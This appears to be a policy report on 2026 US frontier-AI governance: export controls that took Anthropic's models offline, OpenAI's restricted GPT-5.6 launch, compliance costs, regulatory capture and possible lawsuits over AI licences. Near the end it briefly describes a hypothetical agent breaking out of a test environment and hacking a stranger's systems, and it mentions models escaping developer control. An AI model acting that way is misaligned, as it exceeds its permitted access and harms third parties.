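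A source close to Anthropic gave a different account, saying the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call came with no details, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

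The published evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government gave no public account of its own tests. If officials had intelligence about a Chinese group, experts who knew only about Amazon's findings couldn't have taken it into account.

### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

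OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, its head, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Instead, it first gave access to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the criteria were unclear. OpenAI complied, but argued in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

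CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company announced on the night of 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

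Altman's account makes the process sound more demanding than that. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that he did not say what those changes were. Altman approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next model to go more smoothly.

### How long the delays lasted

| Model | Start of delay | End of delay | Days | Who had access in the meantime |
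|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 | No customers |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 | No customers |
| Mythos 5, other partners | 12 June | 1 July or later | At least 19 | Approved organisations, from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | About 20 organisations |

In the table, GPT-5.6's delay starts on the day OpenAI had planned to release it. But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June, so the whole process took at least 27 days.

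Nineteen days is a substantial part of the time a model stays at the frontier. The shutdown took up 23% of the 84 days between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

The shutdown also did harm beyond the days of lost access. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Other European politicians cited the episode as a reason to rely less on American technology.

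### A secret framework and a public accord

In early August the administration finished the testing framework that the June order had called for, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework still hadn't been published. Customers, foreign governments and new AI companies therefore couldn't look up how a review would work or when it had to end.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

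The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company should have a team monitoring the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

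The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The new dates also apply only to the companies, so they don't limit how long the government may hold up a release, which was the problem in June.

Meanwhile, the testing centre's independence had come into question. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that its staff were giving informal reports to a White House office at the administration's request (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

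The centre's judgement helped determine when Fable and GPT-5.6 could be released. Because there is no published standard, outsiders can't check whether it cleared a model for technical or political reasons. This arrangement doesn't prove that anyone has altered a test result.

### "A licensing system in disguise"

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the administration created an "FDA for AI" in practice while denying it. In its view, companies could expect retaliation if they skipped the tests, so the tests were voluntary only in name. Cato also opposes a formal approval process but considers this informal one worse.

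Cato's argument rests on the safeguards a formal system would have to provide. Congress would define the regulator's powers, and the regulator would have to decide on technical grounds connected to specific risks. It would publish its reasons, and companies and scientists could criticise them and appeal against the decision. Anthropic had none of these safeguards. Nobody had suggested beforehand that the government might use export controls in this way, the company heard the evidence against it only verbally, and it got its models back by negotiating in private. Cato points out that nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough.

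The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reaches much the same conclusion. It worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, for instance, an administration could name its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's.

Some observers suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic because the company was already in a legal fight with the Department of War. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against that theory, although OpenAI received a request before its model launched, while Anthropic received an order after its model had launched.

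Cato is right that the informal system is less predictable than formal rules, but it was faster. Fable was back in less than three weeks, far sooner than the FDA decides on a new drug. Cato also says the FDA could order extra reviews for political motives, which weakens the case that formal rules protect against politics. The MONITOR Act, which would legally require approval before release, would improve on the June episode only if it included the standards, reasons and appeals that Cato found missing.

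### The case for acting fast

A government can have good reasons to skip procedure in an emergency. Fable was already on the market, and if the jailbreak had exposed Mythos's full hacking ability, attackers could have begun using it within hours. A round of public comments would have taken weeks. Publishing the evidence might also have taught people the jailbreak or revealed how US intelligence watches Chinese hackers. Informal talks can also end quickly, and in this case a single letter lifted the controls.

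Just Security notes that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private, one-off orders. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

These arguments justify acting before a hearing, but they don't explain why Anthropic couldn't get specific written reasons in private or why the order had no end date. The July FRONTIER Act shows that the government can act quickly and still follow a procedure, since the Act's emergency orders lapse unless the government renews them.

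The emergency argument is weaker still for GPT-5.6, which hadn't been released to the public yet. Officials had known about the model for weeks and could have told OpenAI in advance what test it had to pass. In their defence, the June order had given them until August to work out a test, and the model was ready before the test was.

### Delay without procedure

Fable went offline about a day after Amazon made a phone call, and stopping it required no study, public comment period or lawsuit. The median NEPA impact statement issued in 2024 took about 42 times as long as the Fable shutdown.

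The two processes share some weaknesses. Much like applicants under NEPA before its reforms, Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no guaranteed date for a decision. Altman hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely after a "couple of weeks", and that timing held, but nothing would have forced the government to finish by then. Too little procedure can therefore leave a company as uncertain as too much, even when the wait is short.

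Two companies' experience in one summer is weak evidence of how long such reviews usually take. Nobody can tell whether the delays prevented an attack, or whether officials would have been as quick after a serious accident. The administration was also inventing the process as it went. Later reviews might be faster because companies and officials know what to expect, or slower because more models qualify.

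The attention these models received would be hard to repeat. Officials held scores of meetings about Fable, and two cabinet secretaries were closely involved. Anthropic could send a co-founder to go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, and OpenAI could keep experts in Washington throughout the talks. A small developer with one new model and no contacts in the White House might have waited much longer.

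## Would heavy requirements protect the largest AI companies?

Heavy requirements that applied equally to every AI developer would probably help the largest ones. A fixed compliance cost takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue, and large companies have more influence over lawmakers. Europe's data protection law seems to have favoured large technology companies in this way, at least for a while. US laws on frontier models mostly avoid the problem by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties. Laws that require impact assessments avoid it less well because they also cover ordinary businesses that use AI.

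### Why a fixed cost favours large companies

Suppose an AI law costs every developer $2 million a year for lawyers, an outside auditor and staff to write reports. A small developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, which would cut a 13% profit margin to 3%. A large developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01%. Even if it had ten times as much to document and paid $20 million, it would spend only 0.1%.

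Waiting for approval also favours large companies. A start-up that spends $3 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $9 million to survive a 90-day review, while a large company can keep selling its existing models. Lyons adds that a licence makes companies standardise their products to meet its terms, so they compete in fewer ways.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites a calculation in which fixed compliance costs triple and turn a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This requires compliance to have already taken 10% of the start-up's revenue, which is a strong assumption. The article calls this a "compliance trap", a term also used in HKS Student Review's *Why compliance costs of AI commercialization maybe holding start ups back*. That article's example is PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company that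 spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment and about $150,000 on research and development. But PerceptIn needed permits to put vehicles on the road, so its spending is a poor guide to the cost of documenting a chatbot.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The closest measured evidence comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about 32% by the end of 2018. They conclude that the GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and cut new launches by 47.2%.

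The apps that left generally had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The new apps that were never released probably mattered more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

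They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is. Kollnig and Binns (2022) make this objection in *Response*, add that the study lacks a key variable, and think it probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. New apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the drop in new apps, but that comparison doesn't cover the apps that left. The study also counts apps rather than companies, so it can't show whether large developers gained.

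Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined that question more directly. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and counting visitors. Throughout 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France, and recorded each site's vendors. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Market concentration, a measure of how much a few companies dominate, had risen by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

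Something other than fixed costs may explain this result. A website might keep a large vendor because the vendor's product is better or because the website's lawyers consider that vendor the safer choice. Companies could choose AI developers for similar reasons. Under the 2024 text of Colorado's law, a company needs documents from its AI developer to write its impact assessment, and it may prefer a developer whose documents other companies' lawyers have already accepted.

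The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher than before. Johnson and colleagues can't tell how long the effect would have lasted under other conditions. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and that trend could hide a lasting loss. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw little risk.

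*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews other research on the GDPR and finds modest average costs. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%, and production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. The review describes the unequal effect on small and large companies as the more robust finding, and recommends imposing the heaviest duties only on the largest companies.

### How much AI laws might cost

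Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their costs in this way, so the available figures are forecasts. The best-known forecast is that the EU AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still uses it, citing a study from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the same percentage and an upper estimate of €400,000 for some systems. Fortune's article presents the maximum as a typical cost of "approximately 17 percent".

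The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that new rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions would cost a combined $4.8 billion over ten years. A small business would initially pay $6,058 to $38,225, and a typical business $6,058 to $65,312. Both ranges have the same minimum, which would be expected if much of the cost is fixed. CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby, said the agency had drastically underestimated the cost of its draft rules.

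The official forecasts depend heavily on guesses about how long compliance will take. For an earlier assessment of the California rules, economists assumed that a company would need 120 hours for its first year of risk assessments, at an average of $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that a business hiring a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same work. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours. Two estimated between 400 and 580 hours, and the third estimated 90 to 250. These estimates are also guesses and give little reason to prefer the higher figures.

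Reporting on frontier models looks cheap compared with building them. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from up to 15 companies and estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 per company. Industry groups thought this far too low, and one executive whom Rinehart cites put the cost at up to $815,500 per company. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million, so even the executive's figure is less than 1% of the training cost. These estimates don't cover outside audits or delayed releases, which would cost more than reports.

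The largest forecasts come from opponents of the laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 because of its law. Using its own model, the Chamber estimates that applying the same rules nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population but would account for more than 40% of the national job losses.

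### Do size thresholds solve the problem?

Supporters of frontier rules reply that the most expensive requirements don't apply to small companies. California's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any such threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

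Computation is easy to measure in principle, but it gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million after four years, and a threshold meant for the largest companies would start to apply to much smaller ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that computation thresholds can also miss powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less computation than the usual threshold. Companies could also keep a model just below the threshold by disputing whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to produce training data.

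Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers as companies, as governments already do with banks and insurers. The duties would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. Regulators could then examine a company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

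A spending threshold would keep a start-up exempt even if cheap computation let it train a large model. It would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous one. Legislators therefore have to decide whether it would be worse to impose compliance costs on some small developers or to leave some dangerous models unchecked.

If new duties cost $5 million a year and began at $500 million in revenue, a company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would add $2 million in sales but $5 million in costs. A company with flat sales might try to stay below the threshold. For a company growing by 50% a year, revenue would reach about $750 million a year later, and the cost would matter little.

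A low threshold is more likely to affect a company's decisions. Many businesses lose their exemption from Colorado's assessments when they reach 50 employees, so hiring the fiftieth could add compliance costs. The European Commission proposed extending small businesses' simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to companies just above the size limit, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Eunews (2025) reports expected savings of at least €225 million a year from the simpler paperwork. The change would help growing companies, but it would also create a new threshold at a larger size. The July FRONTIER Act's three tiers spread the increase in requirements over several steps.

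Open-weight developers, which give their models away, may earn too little to meet a revenue threshold but could still meet one based on computation or spending. They could publish a safety report as easily as anyone else, but would find it much harder to control a model after release. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests letting government restrict access to a released model in extreme cases. A developer can't restrict access once people have copied the files, so such a rule would favour companies that sell access through their own servers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The rule also has a good safety reason, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model.

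Heavy requirements might not protect the largest AI companies for long, because a US regulator would have little power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Those developers could take customers from American open-weight developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI would still have competition.

**Small businesses that use AI.** Frontier thresholds don't help a lender or clinic with 60 employees. Under Colorado's 2024 text, it would have to write an impact assessment if it used AI for important decisions. So would Ball's dentist, if the practice were larger. This cost mainly benefits bigger lenders and clinics, although AI developers with ready-made documents could benefit too.

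Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are a different case. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act fall on large developers, so the Act would affect most start-ups only through higher prices. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argued that the Act would make it harder for them to build AI products, S&P Global reports. But start-ups have more reason to worry about state laws that apply to them directly and define the same terms differently from one another.

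### Do leading AI companies want regulation to keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Lyons points to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who asked the Senate for a federal licensing system in 2023. Lyons accepts that Altman is sincere about safety, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's joke that utilities often sought regulation because competition was inconvenient. A licence would protect established companies more than most rules would, because a new company would need one before it could earn anything from its model.

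Other parts of the companies' record fit this charge less well. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a law adds little work for those companies, while a newcomer has to set up the same procedures from scratch. But Anthropic also praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which make it a poor way to shut them out.

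Anthropic's June framework also has high thresholds. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A compliance bill of $5 million would be at most 1% of that revenue or 0.5% of that spending. The duties would reach Anthropic and its main competitors long before a typical start-up.

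Large companies have more opportunity to shape the rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Few start-ups could get that kind of access to lawmakers.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics attacked it as too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the July FRONTIER Act. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court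 to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft bill, so they might compete to offer developers the easiest audit. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI without giving the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

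Parts of the draft were weaker than Anthropic's June framework. The company had said in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It had also suggested licensing evaluators and assigning some at random, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient. The role for the courts was less of a change, because the framework had listed it as one option.

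Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He defended a role for the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a government must be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Hashim makes a similar charge, but says Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the government had targeted it.

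The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power over its own models than that it wanted to burden smaller rivals. Self-certified evaluators would keep audits cheap for every developer the bill covered, and any of them would benefit from a law that made it hard for the government to block models. Companies can therefore capture regulation by weakening it as well as by making it expensive to comply with. Anthropic's influence has limits, however. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the new proposals Amodei published at the end of November met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

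## Who could sue, and could lawsuits hold up a model?

Outsiders can do little in court to stop the release of a frontier model today, because the relevant state laws involve no government approval that a judge could cancel. A federal licence would be such an approval, and rivals, advocacy groups and developers could all try to challenge it. But an ordinary lawsuit takes so long that the model would usually be out of date before the case ended. Lawsuits would delay a release only if a judge blocked it during the case or if fear of being sued slowed the regulator.

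### How a NEPA suit works

NEPA itself gives nobody a right to sue, so opponents of a project sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people challenge a federal agency's final decisions.

An opponent therefore usually has to wait until the agency has approved the project, and must then show "standing", a personal stake in the case. This requires a concrete injury that the decision causes and that a ruling could prevent or repair. A general concern for nature isn't enough, but a hiker who regularly uses a forest can sue over a plan to log it, and an environmental group the hiker belongs to can sue on the hiker's behalf. The Supreme Court relaxed the test slightly for procedural duties in its 1992 *Lujan* decision. Someone who lives beside a proposed dam can sue over a missing impact statement without proving that the statement would have changed the agency's decision.

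The judge normally reads the agency's file, rather than hearing witnesses at a trial, and decides whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge who finds the study inadequate can cancel the approval but can't order the agency to reduce the environmental damage. The agency can fill the gap in its study and approve the same project again.

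Judges can also send a decision back for more work and leave the approval in force in the meantime. In 2023 a judge did this for a lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada. The Bureau of Land Management had not considered a point of mining law, but the judge thought the agency would probably reach the same decision once it had.

A plaintiff who wants to stop a project before the case ends can ask for a temporary order called a preliminary injunction. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm the court couldn't undo later. The judge also weighs the effects on the other side and on the public.

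### What *Seven County* changed

In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its impact statement was 600 pages, with 3,000 more pages of supporting analysis. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled the approval because the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that might follow.

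The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told judges to accept an agency's choices about the length, detail and scope of a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He also wrote that an agency need not study separate projects that its decision might encourage, and that judges should not cancel an approval just because they find a gap in the study.

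The decision makes omissions less risky for agencies, so they should have less need to write long defensive studies. Thomas and colleagues, who want shorter reviews, think it had an immediate effect. About a week later, the appeals court in Washington cited the decision when allowing a pipeline company more time to build without another environmental review. But agencies already won most of their NEPA appeals, so further victories are weak evidence of a change. Agencies may also keep writing long studies until they trust judges to accept short ones.

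### Why disclosure laws leave outsiders little to challenge

If an advocacy group thinks a developer's safety framework ignores an obvious danger, it can complain to the attorney general in California or New York, but it can't enforce either state's law itself. California lets employees sue if a company punishes them for reporting serious dangers, but winning such a case wouldn't stop the company from releasing a model.

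The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act also leaves enforcement against developers to the government, but a government suit could stop a model. The US attorney general can ask a judge to order a developer to comply. Fines for breaking the main reporting and auditing rules can be $1 million a day, so a long violation could cost far more than under the state laws.

The Act requires large developers to file an ownership statement before operating a frontier model. A judge could therefore halt a model because its developer hadn't filed the statement, but the developer could fix the problem by filing it and paying the fee.

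### An imagined suit against a licence

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a proposal to keep advanced AI systems off the market until they meet safety criteria, with the Department of Energy running the evaluations. Suppose Congress passes a similar law, and the department licenses a new model on 1 March after 60 days of tests. Two weeks later, an advocacy group and a rival developer each ask a federal court in Washington to cancel the licence.

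**Standing.** The group's members fear that someone will use the model to make a biological weapon. Everyone shares that risk, and the harm depends on a crime that a stranger may never commit. The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to such claims. In 2024 it unanimously rejected a challenge to the FDA's relaxed rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, because the doctors who sued neither prescribed nor used the drug. The Court also said that an organisation can't acquire standing to sue simply by spending money to oppose a decision.

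The group would do better with a member facing a more specific danger, such as a hospital with old software that the model could easily break into. Courts have sometimes accepted small risks when the plaintiff could put a number on them. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, after experts estimated that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer because of the rule. Nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophes.

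The rival's injury is easier to prove, because the rival expects to lose customers. In 1970 the Supreme Court let companies that sold data processing challenge a federal ruling that allowed banks to sell it too. The rival would also have to convince the judge that its interests are among those the licensing law protects or regulates. A judge might decide that Congress passed a safety law to protect the public, not other AI companies. If the rival passed that test, it would have the best chance of any plaintiff of getting into court, and it would have a commercial reason to want delay.

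The plaintiffs might argue that the department ignored an outside tester's report, or that it tested an earlier version of the model than the one it licensed. If the department had explained its choices, the judge would probably accept its technical judgement. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most to an agency when it makes predictions "at the frontiers of science" within its own field.

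Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Plaintiffs would have much more room to dispute the meaning of a phrase like "acceptable risk" than that of a required score on a named test.

A licensing law would require the model to meet a standard, so opponents of a licence could argue in court that the model didn't meet it, as well as challenging the study. A substantive standard may shorten the regulator's review, but it also gives opponents another ground for suing.

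NEPA cases usually take at least a year in a trial court, and Thomas and colleagues say appeals can easily take two years or more. If a lawsuit over a model's licence took a year and the judge didn't stop the model in the meantime, the developer could sell it throughout. The developer might also have released about four successors by then, if it kept to the 84-day gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Even if the plaintiffs won, the judge might leave the licence in force while the department redid its analysis, especially if hospitals and businesses had come to depend on the model. If the developer had already withdrawn the model, the judge might dismiss the case as pointless.

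A preliminary injunction would be much more serious. If the judge granted one on 1 April and lifted it 90 days later, the delay would be longer than the 64 days it took for an open-weight model to match Fable 5.1. But the advocacy group would struggle to get an injunction, because it would have to show that serious harm was likely, and it has little evidence of that. If it had strong evidence that the model was about to help kill people, a delay would be the right result.

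The suit could also slow later licences. If the judge ruled a year later that the department should have tested the model's safeguards in languages other than English, the department would add those tests to every future review, which might be sensible. But it might also add tests for anything else a plaintiff could think of, as agencies did under NEPA. Even one defeat could delay later models more than it delayed the model in the case.

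### Could a licence need its own environmental review?

A licence might trigger NEPA itself. The law applies to major federal actions, which Congress defined in 2023 as those "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". If officials had discretion to refuse a licence, granting one would probably qualify. The FDA's drug approvals already count, but the agency has long used categorical exclusions to avoid fully studying most of them. One exclusion has covered drugs that would reach rivers and lakes only in tiny concentrations.

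A full impact statement would be necessary only if the release might significantly affect the environment. Effects on jobs or elections wouldn't be enough by themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that nuclear regulators could allow the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to restart without studying residents' fear of another accident, because NEPA covers only effects closely linked to a change in the physical environment. Data centres do affect the physical environment by using a lot of electricity and water, but after *Seven County* the regulator could probably treat them as projects separate from the release.

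Opponents might have a better argument about terrorist attacks. In 2006 an appeals court in San Francisco ruled that nuclear regulators could not refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a nuclear waste store. An appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in a similar case three years later. An opponent of an AI licence could cite the first ruling to demand a study of what would happen if a terrorist used the model to release a pathogen.

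NEPA is more likely to apply to the data-centre licence that Smith described, especially if a developer needed the licence before building. Congress could prevent all these disputes by exempting AI licences from NEPA in the statute that creates them. Otherwise, someone could challenge the same licence first over its safety tests and then over its missing environmental study.

### Suits by developers

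A developer that can't release its product has an obvious injury, so it would have little trouble proving standing. It might argue that its model, or the model's output, is speech. A rule requiring permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow under the First Amendment.

Courts have reached different results for software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption code, even by posting it online. Appeals judges ruled for him in 1999 and treated the code as speech. The court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2001 a different appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

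The second approach would favour an AI rule limited to abilities such as hacking or weapons design. A rule that let officials reject a model for its political answers would be much more vulnerable. The law on chatbots is still unsettled. In May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

Even if courts decided that models are speech, some form of approval might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must decide quickly and, to ban a film, must go to court and prove its case. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would similarly make the government go to court to block a model. Hashim thinks this would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

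Disclosure laws can face First Amendment challenges too, since they compel companies to speak. In 2024 an appeals court sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, in its challenge to parts of a California law that required reports on how platforms handle hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report safety tests should be easier to defend because those reports are more factual. A company might still object to having to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.

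Developers could also bring ordinary administrative-law claims. They might argue that a regulator went beyond the powers Congress gave it, skipped the required public comment period or failed to explain a refusal. They could challenge the approval rules as soon as the regulator issued them, before it had reviewed any models.

The July FRONTIER Act restricts developers' suits over emergency orders. A provisional order may last 45 days, and a developer can't challenge it until a final order replaces it, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. Suing over a final order doesn't automatically suspend it. These limits would help the government keep a model off the market, whereas limits on NEPA lawsuits help projects proceed.

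In return, the bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a judge to block a restriction that didn't follow the procedure. Anthropic didn't have that option in June 2026. The government probably used an export control law that exempts most decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims. The bill might not have helped if the government had justified its order by citing Chinese access to the model instead of a catastrophic risk.

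### Suits for damages after harm

Someone injured by an AI system may be able to sue the company for damages. Such a suit needn't delay the company's next model, because the case concerns what the earlier product did and the company needs nobody's permission to release a new one during the lawsuit. A careful company might still test for longer if it expects to pay for its mistakes.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a developer is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. Breaking a safety law or ignoring industry standards is strong evidence of that failure. An injured person might therefore be able to use a breach of a disclosure law as evidence of negligence, even if only the government can enforce that law. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm even if it was careful.

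The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. Suppose a company tests an AI agent, and the agent breaks out of the test and damages a stranger's computer system. Without the bill, the company might argue that it wasn't responsible because nobody told the agent to do this. The bill's sponsors have such incidents in mind. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

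Hashim and colleagues' summary doesn't make clear whether the stranger would have to prove that the company was careless. The bill also includes civil penalties, which would punish violations but wouldn't necessarily compensate anyone. If the SAFE AI Act delayed a release, the delay would come from its compulsory testing or its power to block models, not its liability rules.

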